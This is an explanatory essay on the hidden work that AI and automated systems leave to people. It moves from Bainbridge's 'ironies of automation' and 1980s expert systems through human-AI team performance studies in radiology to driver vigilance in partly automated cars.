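# AI in roles it was not designed for: the hidden work left to human partners

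## Roles, leftover tasks and the idea of a stand-alone machine

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) often build and test a system as if it would do its job alone. Organisations then use the system among people, who have to supply it with data, watch it, check its answers and finish the cases it cannot handle. Often nobody has planned for this work. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, were describing this pattern in automated plants and aircraft cockpits by the early 1980s, and they soon found it in the first commercial AI programs.

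In an early example from 1984, a writer named Finegold described an experienced engineer working with a program that designs integrated circuits. The engineer could either leave the whole job to the program or do it all by hand. If the engineer chose the program, it had to be left alone until it stopped, with five wires still unconnected for the engineer to deal with. But the engineer did not know why the program had placed the components as it had, or why it had failed to connect the last five wires, and so "must rethink the entire problem from the beginning". *Cognitive Technologies* (Woods, 1985), an article on how people and decision-making programs work together, quoted the passage as a fair picture of where much AI was heading.

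The program in this story has a role mismatch, because its developers built it to work alone and its users needed it to work with an engineer. The engineer is its human partner, which here means anyone whose work a system depends on, whether or not that work is in their job description. The rethinking is a hidden burden, which is work that a system creates for people and that nobody planned, staffed or counted.

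The program left only five wires unfinished, so a score that counted finished wires would make it look excellent. Such a score measures stand-alone accuracy, which is how often a system is right when it works alone. Joint performance covers the results the person and the system produce together, including the human time they took. In Finegold's case, joint performance may have been no better than that of an engineer working without the program.

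### Dividing work by who does it better

Designers have long had a method for deciding what to leave to people: they analyse the functions a system has to carry out, then ask whether a person or a machine should perform each one. Henneman, Frick and colleagues (1951) wrote *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* for an American board that wanted better air traffic control. The psychologist Paul Fitts edited the report, and a list in it is now known by his name. It contains 11 statements about what people and machines each do better. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, note that the method was later nicknamed MABA-MABA, from "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

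The Fitts list has lasted despite its many critics. De Winter and Dodou defend it in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, arguing that it meets six criteria for a good scientific theory, including plausibility and explanatory adequacy. It is plausible, because if machines calculate faster and people improvise better, it seems unreasonable to assign the work any other way.

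By 1983, however, several researchers had concluded that the approach was no longer enough. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gathered their objections in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper that became a classic of the field. She wrote that the list takes no account of how the person and the computer fit together, or of how to maintain the skills and motivation of the person who remains. She also pointed out that automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder.

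That last point is the most serious objection to the list, which treats a job as a set of separate tasks, each of which stays the same whoever does the others. The chip designer's case shows how this can fail. Someone who has just placed all the other wires can connect the last five with modest effort, but it is a very large task for anyone else. A designer could be right that engineers handle awkward wires better than programs do, assign those wires to the engineer, and still end up with a bad arrangement. So the list may well be a sound account of relative strengths, as De Winter and Dodou argue, without being much of a guide to what a job becomes once a machine does most of it.

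Hollnagel and Dekker also complain that engineers have always compared people with machines by the machine's standards. Fitts wrote of "the relative fallibility of a man to a machine". A designer who starts from that comparison will tend to see the human share of the work as something to reduce.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's argument starts with such a designer. She focuses on the process industries, where a control system runs a plant more or less continuously, and takes some examples from the flight deck. She defines an irony as a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what one might expect.

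The designer sees the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so tries to remove the operator from the system. The first irony is that designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. Bainbridge admitted that the evidence for this was thin, because the people who had collected figures found them hard to interpret and did not like to publish them. The second irony is that the operator still has to do whatever work "the designer cannot think how to automate".

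These leftover tasks have only one thing in common, which is that a machine could not do them when the designer drew up the plans. Nobody chose them because they make a sensible job, or even because people are good at them, as Fitts's list would have required. Bainbridge called the result "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and observed that designers may have given little thought to supporting the person who has to do them.

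In an automated plant, the operator is mostly left with two duties: monitoring the automatic system and, if it is not working properly, either calling someone more experienced or performing a takeover. A takeover means assuming control after the automation has failed or disengaged.

Monitoring is difficult because human attention is limited, but it also poses a logical problem. The company installed the computer because it makes the decisions better than the operator did, and now expects the operator to check them. A computer can weigh more factors than a person, and do it faster, so no person can verify in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. If the company automated the decisions because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to see why that same judgement would be good enough to check them. Bainbridge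 concluded that the human monitor has an impossible task.

Taking over from an automatic system is harder than running the plant by hand. Manual operators stay in practice and keep an up-to-date picture of the process in their heads. Bainbridge noted that they may come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before a shift to build that picture. An operator who has spent months watching an automatic system has lost some of the practice and may have no current picture at all. Takeover is also likely to happen when something is wrong with the process and it needs unusual handling. The operator then needs to be more skilled and less burdened than average, but is probably less skilled and more burdened.

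The problem may not show for a while. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, skills that the next generation of operators would never acquire. Some operators evidently felt the loss. At one automated plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift because operators otherwise switched the process back to manual. The paper's last irony is that the automated systems that need human intervention least often may need the most spending on training, since their operators get so little practice on the job.

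Bainbridge's argument rests on reasoning supported by studies of skill and memory, not on a measurement of how much work automation leaves to people, and she did not claim that it holds everywhere. Where shutting a process down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge recommends that the machine do so automatically. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, a reliable automatic response is necessary, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. The ironies apply to systems between these two cases, such as an aircraft in flight, which nobody can simply switch off but which give a person some time to act.

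### The machine expert

Bainbridge's operators looked after machines that controlled physical processes. Woods, then at the Westinghouse research centre in Pittsburgh, asked what happens when the machine's product is advice. Much of the commercial interest in AI at the time was in expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists to problems such as diagnosing a disease or a faulty machine. Woods analysed an imaginary expert system, a "machine expert" whose developers had concentrated on getting its answers usually right. He left readers to judge how closely it resembled the products they knew.

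The user starts a session with the machine expert. The program then controls data gathering, prompting the user for one item after another. It offers a solution, and some versions can also display a justification. Finally, the user acts on the solution or overrides it.

The developers have automated the reasoning but left the user to collect facts from the world and carry out the decision. These are leftover tasks in Bainbridge's sense, although the user is now a physician or an engineer, and the designer may not have thought of the user as an operator at all. Woods remarked that the aim of interface design here becomes "to use the human as an interface between the machine and its environment".

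The expert user's first role is therefore to gather data. Woods cites two developers of medical software who suggested letting physicians enter facts they considered important, even if the program didn't use them, so that they would be more willing to accept its answers. In Woods's view, physicians' reluctance to accept a system is usually a symptom of bad design, and developers who add features like this are wrongly treating it as a defect of the user.

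The user's second role is to filter out the wrong answers that even a usually correct machine sometimes gives. Woods thought that developers had badly underestimated this work of verification, the checking of a system's output before anyone relies on it. The machine often gives a list of possibilities with a confidence value beside each, so the user must first decide whether to treat the most likely one as the answer or a less likely one that would be disastrous to miss. The confidence values can also mislead, because they often support only a ranking, while the display presents the differences between them as meaningful. In 1985, researchers knew very little about how well people could tell a machine's correct solutions from its incorrect ones, or how much expertise they needed to do it.

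A good explanation of each answer ought to help, but some commercial developers had reasons not to offer one. Woods had heard them worry that a series of explanations would reveal enough of the program's rules to help a competitor. Others feared that users who learned to diagnose faults from the explanations would take the skill elsewhere and compete with the firm.

A person can check a machine's answer by solving the problem independently and comparing the results, but this loses the labour savings that the machine was supposed to provide. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer aid than without it, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer's as well. Woods adds that having two solvers do the same thing gives a system redundancy, but the system might gain more if each contributed something the other lacks.

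### Responsible, but able only to accept or reject

A user who suspects a bad answer is still responsible for what happens to the patient or the machine, and may in principle overrule the program. But the program has run the whole investigation, so in practice the user can only accept or reject its conclusion. Woods called this a responsibility-authority double bind and expected people to respond in one of two ways. Some would reject whatever the program produced and find grounds for calling it unreliable. Others would in effect stop deciding, because the consequences of a mistaken override were too serious. People who refer a problem to a human specialist seldom face this double bind, because they generally hand over authority and responsibility together.

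Woods and several colleagues returned to the double bind in *Behind Human Error*, a 1994 book on how accidents come to be blamed on individuals. They counted the ways in which a practitioner can turn out, in hindsight, to have been wrong. One is to reject the machine's advice when it was right, and another is to follow it when it was mistaken. The third is crueller: the practitioner correctly distrusts the advice, works on the problem alone and fails to solve it. Calling the machine's output "only advice" does not help with any of these. (The legal side of such blame is a subject of its own.)

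The book describes the evidence on splitting responsibility from authority as limited but consistent, and part of it involves no AI. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American regulators encouraged utilities to write detailed work procedures, and the managers of one nuclear plant required staff to follow theirs to the letter. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted one another. Hirschhorn, who studied the plant, found that workers were at fault if they departed from a procedure and something went wrong, but also if they obeyed a bad one. They coped through what Hirschhorn called a covert work system, in which, as one of them put it, they did "what the boss wanted, not what he said". Coping with this double bind was also a hidden burden on the workers. The case suggests that the double bind comes from how an organisation divides up a job, and that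 a computer is only one way to create it.

Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians who repaired a device with the help of an expert system. *Behind Human Error* cites their results as evidence on the arrangement that Woods had analysed, in which the program is in charge of the diagnosis and the person answers its questions. The book calls this form of cooperation "very brittle in the face of complicating factors", meaning that it breaks down when a case departs from the standard one. A fault may be new, local conditions may be special, someone may slip in carrying out an instruction, or the expert system may contain a bug. Recovering from any of these takes a person who is actively working on the problem, and the question-and-answer format does not allow for that. Technicians can only think for themselves in parallel with the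 dialogue, and the program does not benefit from their thinking.

A better machine than the expert systems of the 1980s might have needed less human help, but Woods had evidence that poor reasoning was not the only problem. Alty and Coombs had studied sessions in which human specialists advised users of a university's computers. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser took control, asked for particular facts and delivered a solution with little explanation. The solution usually worked, but often for a problem related to the user's rather than the one the user had. In the better sessions, the adviser and user shared control and worked out together what the problem was. The poor advisers were intelligent and knew their subject, yet they failed in the same way as the expert systems.

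Woods therefore recommended treating the person and the program together as the system. A good system should then achieve more than either could alone, rather than just contain a program that is usually right. Woods warned that a badly joined pair may even do worse than the machine by itself.

### Murphy's law of autonomous robots

The argument applies not only to systems that give advice but also to robots, which are supposed to act without anybody at the controls. In *Envisioning human-robot coordination in future operations*, Woods, Tittle and colleagues (2004) argue that developers underestimate how much their machines will need to coordinate with people in complicated real settings. They give two reasons. Automated agents are brittle because they are literal-minded, and people are far better than machines at coordinating, so people do most of the adjusting.

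Their paper is also the source of a rule named after the roboticist Robin Murphy, which Shneiderman (2020) quotes in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. The rule is that any deployment of robots "will fall short of the target level of autonomy", and that this creates or worsens a shortage of ways to coordinate with the "human problem holders", the people who are left with the problem.

The rule claims that robots fall short of the autonomy their developers intended, and that they also tend to lack good ways to call for help, show their state and hand over the task. The first claim is unsurprising. The second is more interesting, because the shortfall would do limited harm if robots had these features. Developers tend to leave them out because they design for the intended level of autonomy, at which nobody would need them. The rule is a generalisation from experience, not a measured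 regularity, and it has exceptions. Shneiderman, although a critic of the drive for autonomy, accepts that airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers must act without human involvement because there is no time for it, and that such devices can be reliable after very careful design and testing. Their tasks are narrow, though, unlike those of a robot in a disaster zone or on a city street.

As AI improves, the tasks left over for people can become fewer and harder at the same time. Each advance takes something off the list, but *No AI Is an Island* (Johnson and Vera, 2019) argues that the more intelligent a system is, the more skill in collaboration it needs. Bainbridge had said something similar about control systems, that the more advanced the system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be. Whether the drop in the number of tasks outweighs the rise in their difficulty depends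 on the workplace and the work people do there. That work includes watching automated systems and taking over from them, remotely assisting driverless vehicles that cannot decide how to proceed, sorting true alerts from false ones, verifying and correcting what generative AI produces, and the everyday repair work of adjusting, explaining and working around a system until it is usable.

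## What gets left out when a system is built to be accurate alone

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as "will repay the loan" and "will not". Developers usually train it on thousands of past cases with known answers. For each case, the program assigns a probability to every possible answer. A formula scores those probabilities, and the training procedure adjusts the program to improve the score. The most popular formula is log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer. The loss on a case is about 0.01 if that probability was 99%, and about 2.3 if it was 10%.

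Log-loss depends only on the program's probabilities and the correct answers, so it leaves out the person using the program. If the program is 60% sure of an answer, somebody may have to work through the case from the beginning, but their time doesn't add to the loss. Log-loss also leaves out what the person knows, so correcting an error that any clerk would have caught improves the score as much as correcting one that everybody would have missed. It doesn't include how the person is likely to respond, either. A user who distrusts an unsure answer will discard it, so its accuracy no longer matters, but training still rewards improving it.

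This matters only because programs make errors, and the training formula influences where those errors fall. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2021) argues that when a person will use the program, developers should train it to improve the results the two achieve together, even if the program itself becomes slightly less accurate.

### Team utility

Bansal and colleagues study a simple arrangement in which the program offers an answer with a confidence value. The person either accepts the answer or ignores it and solves the case alone. A correct final answer earns one point and a wrong one loses β points, where β is at least 1. If the person solves the case, the scoring also deducts λ points for time and effort, whatever the result.

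| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts the program's answer | 1 | −β |
| Person solves the case | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

Team utility is the number of points the pair can expect to earn. Suppose the person solves cases correctly with probability *a*. Accepting an answer that has confidence *p* earns *p* − (1 − *p*)β on average, and solving the case earns *a* − (1 − *a*)β − λ. A rational person accepts when the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

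*p* ≥ *a* − λ/(1 + β).

For a person who is always right, the threshold is 0.75 when an error loses one point (β = 1) and λ is 0.5. If an error loses five points, the threshold rises to about 0.92 and the person handles more cases.

The person ignores the program's answers below the threshold, so its accuracy there has no effect on team utility. A developer can therefore accept lower accuracy on those cases to get more answers, and more reliable ones, above the threshold. Log-loss would rise whenever this change made the program's probabilities worse overall.

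The researchers tried this on two artificial datasets and four real ones, which covered credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital. No people took part; the formula above stood in for the user. On the hospital data, retraining a simple linear model lowered its accuracy by 0.4 percentage points and raised its expected team utility from 0.694 to 0.76. But expected utility gives an accepted answer more credit when the program assigned a higher probability to the truth. When the researchers counted only the points from right and wrong final answers, the retrained model scored 0.765, compared with 0.80 for the original. This realised utility fell on all four real datasets, for both types of model they tested.

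To test whether the training procedure was at fault, the researchers made smaller versions of the datasets so that they could search the possible linear models exhaustively. The search found models with higher realised utility for two of the four real datasets, but the gains were under 0.01 points. The mathematical argument that accuracy is the wrong target therefore holds, but the proposed replacement has not yet shown a worthwhile benefit on real data.

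On one of the credit datasets, the most accurate linear model was right 73% of the time. A perfectly accurate person using it had an expected utility of 0.487, compared with 0.5 if they decided every case without it. A buyer who knew only the model's stand-alone accuracy could not have told that it would leave this person worse off. After retraining, the model was uncertain about every case, which left all the decisions to the person.

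### A hundred cases

An invented example shows how a less accurate system can be the better partner. System A gets 90 of 100 cases right but doesn't indicate which ten are wrong. System B gets 86 right and flags 30 cases as uncertain. It is right in 17 of the 30 cases it flags and 69 of the 70 it doesn't. A person who is right 85% of the time is available to help.

| Arrangement | Right answers | Cases the person decides |
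|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 85 | 100 |
| System A alone | 90 | 0 |
| System A, with the person deciding 30 cases picked at random | 88.5 | 30 |
| System B alone | 86 | 0 |
| System B, with the person deciding the 30 flagged cases | 94.5 | 30 |

The person can expect to get 25.5 of B's flagged cases right, which brings the total from 69 to 94.5. The same amount of work on A's cases lowers the total, because without flags the person mostly replaces answers that were already right. A gets four more cases right than B when each works alone, but when the person decides 30 cases for each system, B's total is six higher than A's and 4.5 higher than what A gets alone.

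Joint performance also includes the work of the 30 reviews. In the team-utility model, B's team comes out ahead only if each review deducts less than 0.15 × (1 + β) points. When an error loses one point (β = 1), that limit is 0.3, so if each review deducts half a point, the organisation does better to accept all of A's answers. When an error loses five points (β = 5), the limit rises to 0.9, and B is the better choice for all but the most laborious reviews. A buyer therefore needs to know what staff time and mistakes cost before choosing between the two systems.

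The example also assumes, as Bansal and colleagues do, that the person is equally accurate on flagged and unflagged cases. This will often be false, since a blurred image is hard for anyone to read. Suppose the person still gets 85 of the 100 cases right overall, but only 21 of the 30 flagged cases and 64 of the other 70. B's team then gets 90 right, the same as A alone, but the person has had to review 30 cases. If the person gets fewer than 17 of the flagged cases right, their decisions are worse than the uncertain answers they replace.

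Whether it helps to hand a case to a person therefore depends heavily on why the program is uncertain. If the case is intrinsically difficult, handing it over may achieve little, but if the program only lacks a fact that the person has, the person may find the case easy.

### A diagnostic program as an adviser

Radiologists often have facts of this kind. A cloudy patch on a chest X-ray can be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough in the patient's history suggests pus from pneumonia. Without a cough, cancer becomes more likely. CheXpert, an academic program from 2019 trained on 224,316 images from 65,240 patients, estimates the probability of various chest conditions from the X-ray alone.

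Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave CheXpert's estimates to professional radiologists to see whether they would diagnose better. CheXpert was trained to label images by itself, but here it advised people who were also looking at the images. This role mismatch is common in radiology, where most commercial products support a radiologist instead of working alone.

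The experiment involved 227 radiologists and 324 past cases from Stanford's hospitals. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with CheXpert's probabilities, with the clinical history, or with both. Of the 227, 159 read different cases under each of these four conditions. Another 33 read the same 60 cases under all four, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier readings. The remaining 35 read 50 cases first without CheXpert and then with it. Before starting, the radiologists studied 50 example cases with CheXpert's output and learned that CheXpert used only the X-ray.

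For each patient, the radiologists marked the probability of each condition on a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers compared these answers with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists, who had seen both the X-ray and the history. This standard can be wrong about a patient, and for many chest conditions no definitive test can establish the truth. The main results held when the researchers built the standard in several other ways.

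CheXpert alone agreed with the specialists more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. When the radiologists saw its estimates, the average gap between its estimates and theirs shrank by 18.3%, but they did not become more accurate on average, and they worked about 4% more slowly. Access to the clinical history, which CheXpert never had, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4.0%.

A statistical combination of CheXpert's estimates with the radiologists' scored 0.88, compared with 0.85 for CheXpert alone, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect separation of sick from healthy. The radiologists missed this gain because CheXpert helped them in some cases and hurt them in others. They became more accurate when it put the probability of a condition close to zero, but less accurate when its estimate was in the uncertain middle range or when they had been confident, before seeing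 it, that the condition was absent.

More information should not make an ideal reasoner worse on average, so the researchers looked for errors in how radiologists revised their beliefs. They estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source, on a scale where an ideal reasoner gives both a weight of 1. The radiologists gave their own judgement a weight of 0.88 and CheXpert's evidence 0.26, a pattern Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. By itself, this neglect would only waste information, because a radiologist who underweights good advice still revises their belief in the right direction, but not far enough.

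The more harmful error was signal dependence neglect, which means treating the program's estimate as independent evidence even though it came from the same image. Suppose one patient in ten has a condition, a radiologist who has studied the X-ray puts the probability at 50%, and CheXpert puts it at 30%. Taken alone, 30% is well above one in ten, so it looks like further evidence that the patient is ill. With the weights from the experiment, the radiologist would go up to about 59%. But CheXpert's lower estimate came from the same X-ray, so it may well be a reason to go down. When CheXpert's probability lay between 20% and 60%, the radiologists' actual estimates rose on average, while an ideal reasoner's would have fallen.

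Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should decide each case, given how these radiologists actually behaved. For cloudy patches in the lungs, if a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, CheXpert should decide almost everything, because a radiologist's time costs more than it saves. As the cost of a miss rises, radiologists should decide up to 51% of the cases, most of them without seeing CheXpert's estimate. They conclude that radiologists should mostly work "next to as opposed to with AI". If the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would have gone to a radiologist with CheXpert's help.

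In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), the economist David Autor and the technology executive James Manyika draw a different lesson from the experiment. They distinguish automation tools, such as dishwashers, which replace human expertise, from collaboration tools, such as stethoscopes, which need it. In their view, CheXpert was an automation tool that could not automate the whole job, and "bad automation tools" also make bad collaboration tools. A radiologist who disagreed with CheXpert could not discuss with it what each had overlooked, as two doctors could.

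Diagnostic accuracy did not change on average, so Autor and Manyika overstate the result when they say it declined. Radiologists could set the slider anywhere and often moved it part of the way, so the binary choice that Autor and Manyika say a doctor faced when she disagreed with the software, between its judgement and her own, fits the machine expert that Woods analysed in 1985 better than it fits this experiment. Their main point is more persuasive, because CheXpert supplied a probability without indicating how much it added to what the radiologist had already seen, and that is difficult to work out. But the experiment tested only one tool, so it cannot show that a more collaborative one would have done better.

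It also could not show how radiologists adapt over years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced a program that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it reported, but by the second year they rejected 12%. Some still rejected half, and others accepted nearly all. The radiologists may have learned when the program was reliable, or they may have stopped checking as carefully. Patient mortality did not change, which is mildly reassuring, but mortality is too coarse a measure to settle the question.

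### Where combinations gain and lose

Radiology is one profession, and CheXpert is an old program. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) takes a wider view, pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports 370 comparisons as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

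People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Comparing assisted people only with unassisted people will therefore usually show a success, even where the AI alone would have done better.

The results varied widely across experiments and depended most on whether the people or the AI were better at the task alone. Adding the AI to people who outperformed it produced a gain of 0.46 over the people alone, while adding people to a stronger AI produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. In one set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the combination with 69%. At identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people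 who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine. If so, as AI improves, human involvement will lower accuracy on more tasks unless the way the two work together also changes.

The type of task also mattered. Combinations lost 0.27 when people had to choose among fixed options and gained 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain on creative tasks came from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

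Showing people the AI's confidence, or an explanation of its answer, made no significant difference. This finding may not apply to system B, whose advantage came entirely from its flags. In over 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, and their gain of 0.22 is too uncertain to rely on. The meta-analysis is therefore mainly evidence about advice, and offers little evidence about an arrangement in which people decide the flagged cases and leave the rest alone.

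The experiments also gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the same 74 papers and found that the typical study lasted a single session of about 30 trials, without practice. Only ten had conditions that told participants the correct answer after each case. When people got explanations without this feedback, the human–AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31. When they got both, it did better by 0.30, though the uncertainty range included zero. An explanation may be of little use to people who never find out whether the answer it supported was right. However, none of the studies tested feedback by giving it to only some participants, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

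Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. The newest synthesis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), comes from the same team as the 2024 one and covers only generative AI. It used AI agents to find and read the studies, and by October 2026 it had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with generative AI did better than people alone by 0.53. Only 171 comparisons also included the AI working alone, and in these the combination fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Making AI more capable has evidently not been enough to close the gap.

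This time, combinations did better on both measures when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead to follow up, because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways and because the team checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. The pooled figures also mix accuracy, speed and creative quality, so they do not show how much human time went into a gain in accuracy.

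### What the person needs from the machine

Research on what makes a machine good to work with is older than generative AI. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, trace it to two sources. Klein and colleagues (2004) listed ten challenges for making automation a "team player", among them maintaining common ground, the shared understanding that coordination depends on. Johnson and colleagues, in their theory of coactive design, started from how people and machines depend on each other in a task and derived three requirements for the machine. It should be observable, so people can see what it is doing; predictable, so they can anticipate its next step; and directable, so they can change its course.

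In Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team?*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni objects that calling AI a partner anthropomorphises it, and prefers to treat it as a powerful tool. The three requirements apply to tools too, since a person also needs to see, anticipate and control what a power saw does. Meeting them takes design work that a developer who aims only for stand-alone accuracy has no reason to do.

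The 1984 chip-design program was not observable, because it didn't show the engineer its reasoning. If it had displayed each placement and the reason for it as it worked, the engineer could have followed along and stepped in earlier. The finished wires would have been the same, so a score that counted them would not have changed.

Predictability includes being able to tell when the machine is likely to be wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues call the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary, and argue that people need to know where it lies. Tesla drivers, for example, may learn to override the Autopilot driver-assistance system in sun glare or on certain roads. A simple boundary is easier to learn than an irregular one, even if the system with the irregular boundary makes fewer errors. An update that makes the system more accurate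 can also move the boundary, so that drivers who learned the old one misjudge when to override the system.

CheXpert was not directable. A radiologist who knew that the patient had no cough could not enter that fact and get a new estimate. The radiologist had to work out how the fact should change the program's estimate. The experiment suggests that people do this leftover task badly.

The machine should also signal its limits, as system B does with its flags. Developers can train a system to defer to a person on cases it is likely to get wrong. A confidence value can serve the same purpose if it is well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. But a good signal is not enough if people misread it. CheXpert's middling probabilities indicated uncertainty, and those were the ones that misled the radiologists.

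When a machine passes a case to a person, it needs to pass on the context. Otherwise the person has to reconstruct what happened, which is part of what *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) calls "invisible compensatory labor". Autor and Manyika give the example of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The airspeed sensors froze over and the autopilot disengaged, returning control to the pilots amid at least 19 warning and caution messages. The aircraft could still fly, but the crew could not work out what was happening, and it crashed.

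Autor and Manyika contrast the autopilot with the head-up display, a transparent screen that puts the aircraft's direction, pitch, power and speed in the pilot's line of sight. If the display fails during a landing, there is no sudden handover, because the pilot is already flying. Airlines have had fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with these displays than when an automatic system lands the aircraft. The display automates less, so the pilot does more of the work on every landing, including the many where nothing goes wrong.

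## Watching an automated system and taking over when it fails

A pilot who lands with a head-up display is already flying when something goes wrong, whereas the driver of a partly automated car has to take over. The car industry classifies such cars as Level 2, meaning that they steer and control their own speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to intervene. The driver's most important remaining task is to notice what the car has missed.

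On the evening of 24 February 2024, a man was driving a Ford Mustang Mach-E from San Antonio to Houston, Texas, using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take both hands off the wheel on approved highways while a camera on the steering column checks where they are looking. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered to avoid a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane. The Ford hit it at 74.7 mph, and the Honda's driver died.

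The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's records. According to its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the night was clear, the road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in plain view from 1,300 feet away, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed.

| Seconds before impact | Events |
|---|---|
| 29 | The car alerts the driver, who has looked away from the road for at least five seconds |
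| 12 | The Honda comes into view |
| 8 | The car alerts the driver again, after at least five more seconds of looking away; the Honda is about 880 feet ahead |
| 5 to 0 | The driver looks at the central screen for four seconds in total and at the road for one, in glances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds |

The driver said he had been following directions to a charging station. The timing of the second alert implies that he was looking away when the Honda came into view. An attentive driver would have had time to react, and the driver of a car ahead had just changed lanes to avoid the Honda. The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to distraction caused by the man's overreliance on BlueCruise. That explanation is fair but incomplete, because research on monitoring gives reason to expect such lapses from careful people too.

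### A long, quiet watch

Vigilance is the ability to stay alert for rare events over a long period. Psychologists began to study it during the Second World War, when British airmen searching for submarines by radar missed more blips as a flight went on. The airmen were well trained and had good reason to try hard. At the Royal Air Force's request, the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the task called the Clock Test. A pointer moved in steps, and the watcher had to report an occasional double step. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. In later experiments, at least half of the total decline came within the first 15 minutes.

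Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break, or feedback on how well people were doing reduced or removed the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research. If the same is true of drivers, a warning in the owner's manual to stay alert will do little.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. Watchers may become less able to tell a signal from its background, or they may see just as well but want stronger evidence before they respond. The review adds a simpler possibility, that they have stopped attending to the display because they are looking elsewhere or daydreaming. This would be hard to distinguish in the data from a mixture of the other two.

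Demanding stronger evidence would also explain why people miss rare signals more often than common ones. If half of all road scenes contained a hazard, a slight hint would make a hazard more likely than not. If only one scene in 100 does, the evidence has to favour a hazard by more than 99 to 1. A watcher who has learned how rare hazards are will therefore dismiss many doubtful signs, usually correctly. The NTSB cites an experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe in which people saw brief road scenes, 1% of which contained hazards. They missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time.

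As engineers make an automated system more reliable, its remaining failures become harder for a person to catch. Early experience also affects detection. In several experiments in the National Academies' review, people who began with frequent signals detected more of them after the signals became rare.

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether drivers became less vigilant in a simulated automated car. Participants watched the road for hazards for 40 minutes. Over time, they detected far fewer and responded more slowly to those they did detect. In a follow-up with 60 drivers, accuracy fell by 7% to 21% over the drive, according to Electronics360, an engineering news site. The hazards were vehicles that had stopped dangerously at junctions or strayed into the driver's lane, which the simulated car could not detect. Participants had been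 told that they need not steer, brake or accelerate, so the experiment did not measure how well people take over. In Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), Greenlee said that drivers must stay alert until such cars are completely reliable, and that the research "clearly shows that is not happening".

### Why watching is tiring

In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) review the evidence that watching for something that seldom happens is demanding. It looks like rest, and researchers had long regarded it as dull but undemanding.

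Part of the evidence comes from the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate how demanding, effortful and frustrating a task was. The National Academies describe several experiments in which vigilance tasks scored near the top of this scale, generally above mental arithmetic and grammatical reasoning. Mental demand and frustration contributed most to these scores. In one 40-minute watch, people's fatigue ratings rose by 120%.

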